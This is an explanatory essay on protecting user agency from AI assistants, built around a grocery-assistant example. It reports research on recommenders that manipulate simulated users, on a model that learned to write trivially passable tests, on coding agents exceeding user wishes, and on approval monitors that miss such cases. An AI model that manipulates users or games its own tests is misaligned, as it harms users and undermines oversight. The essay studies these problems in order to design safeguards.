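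These were simulated users, in a setting chosen so that long-term training would manipulate them. The simulation also revealed a problem for auditors, because estimates from the researchers' learned model of users made the harmful system look much better than it was. When the researchers trained the unpenalised recommender in simulation and evaluated it with that model, its total score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the penalised system higher.

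A penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences could discourage the grocery assistant from gradually making them easier to serve, for example by leading them to prefer whatever is simplest to reorder. But it would also penalise good changes, such as when someone discovers through the assistant that they enjoy cooking.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a better formula could tell good influence from bad. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, leaving her content. An assistant that follows her original wishes would overrule her current ones. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which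 preferences should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in many settings, the best action by its standard was to do nothing.

A choice requirement can't settle which version of Alice is right, but expiry dates and easy reversal let her decide again. The assistant will still have partly shaped her later answer, which is another reason to compare her with users of a neutral version.

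### Scoring one step at a time

Training can also ignore later rewards. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be, and training rewards the action on that judgment alone, not on its actual consequences. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that almost any program would pass, but MONA did not.

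A reviewer would score the grocery assistant's request when the assistant makes it, and nothing that happened in the following year would change the score. The reviewer must not see whether the user agreed. The researchers found that when approval depends on outcomes, the model can again learn to set up rewards in advance.

The method doesn't prevent manipulation within a single message, and it still rewards the model for impressing the reviewer. The researchers don't recommend it for today's systems, because it may also stop models from learning good strategies that people don't understand. A developer could avoid most of that problem by applying the method only to requests for agreement, where a strategy that reviewers can't understand would be unwelcome anyway.

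With these additions, the developer's rule might read:

> The assistant may choose the weekly order only if the user agreed to this when asked the published neutral question. It may raise the subject no more than once every six months, unless the user raises it first. Users who refuse must get the same help as before. Either answer expires after six months, and the user can reverse it at any time with one message. Training must not reward agreement, either immediately or through later results. The developer must show by randomized comparison that the assistant changes the rate of agreement by no more than three percentage points in either direction, overall and in each group named in advance. At least one audit measure must not be used in training or in choosing between versions.

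The three-point limit is a judgment about how much influence to tolerate, and a developer with too few users to test it may have to accept a higher limit.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, already operate under a choice requirement. By default, many ask permission before editing files or running commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these prompts.

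That figure alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading, since a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. A better test would insert a few harmless requests that any attentive user should refuse, and count the approvals. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens. Users should know in advance that such tests may occur.

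Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let an AI agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they were paying no closer attention.

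Anthropic responded partly by having its agent ask users for permission less often. In 2025 it introduced a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely without reaching other files or websites. In the company's own use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. The later "auto mode" has a second model approve or block actions on the user's behalf. In Anthropic's tests, that model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The sample is small, but those misses are a reason to keep asking users about actions they can't undo.

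The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. A grocery assistant could likewise use separate software to ask for the user's agreement.

The experience with coding agents is also a reason not to make the grocery assistant confirm every order after the user has handed over the decision. People who got fifty-two nearly identical requests a year would learn to tap "yes" automatically. It would be better for the assistant to ask once whether it may take over, and then ask only about unusual orders, such as one from a new shop or one that costs twice the normal amount.

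### What developers promise about user agency

Much of this lies outside existing law on AI. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A pushy grocery assistant probably wouldn't meet that threshold, so users depend largely on developers' promises and on whether anyone tests them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, has listed human agency as one of five central values since October 2026. Another of the five, faithfulness to human intent, is the foundation. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people value.

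A tester could check this with pairs of messages. The assistant should take over when a user writes "choose everything from now on", which is an instruction, and ask when a user writes "I'm sick of making this list", which is only a complaint. The tester should count both kinds of error, because an assistant that always asks would otherwise get a perfect score. The case is harder when the assistant has pressed the user into saying "yes". That instruction is a poor sign of what the user values, and an assistant that follows it faithfully will still fail the choice requirement.

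Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific about influence. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives and should not persuade them by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Companies that deploy Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not direct it to manipulate them against their interests. The constitution also includes a check: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

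A developer can run that check as an experiment. Half of the users would read an accurate statement before answering, such as "more people agree to this wording than to a plain question". If 65% agreed without the statement and 45% agreed with it, much of the wording's influence would have depended on people not noticing it. The developer should base the statement on test results, because the model's explanation of why it chose the wording may be wrong.

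*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests more broadly how well AI assistants support human agency. It uses language models to write simulated requests and grade assistants' replies on six points, including whether they leave important decisions to the user, ask clarifying questions and avoid manipulating the user's values. The researchers found low to moderate support. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so the overall score alone would have hidden their main weakness. More capable models did not consistently score higher.

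A benchmark that grades what assistants write can compare many of them cheaply before release, but it involves no real person making a decision. An assistant could score well by asking politely and mentioning both options, yet still get many more people to hand over their grocery shopping than a neutral question would. Only a test comparing the two questions with real users would reveal that difference.
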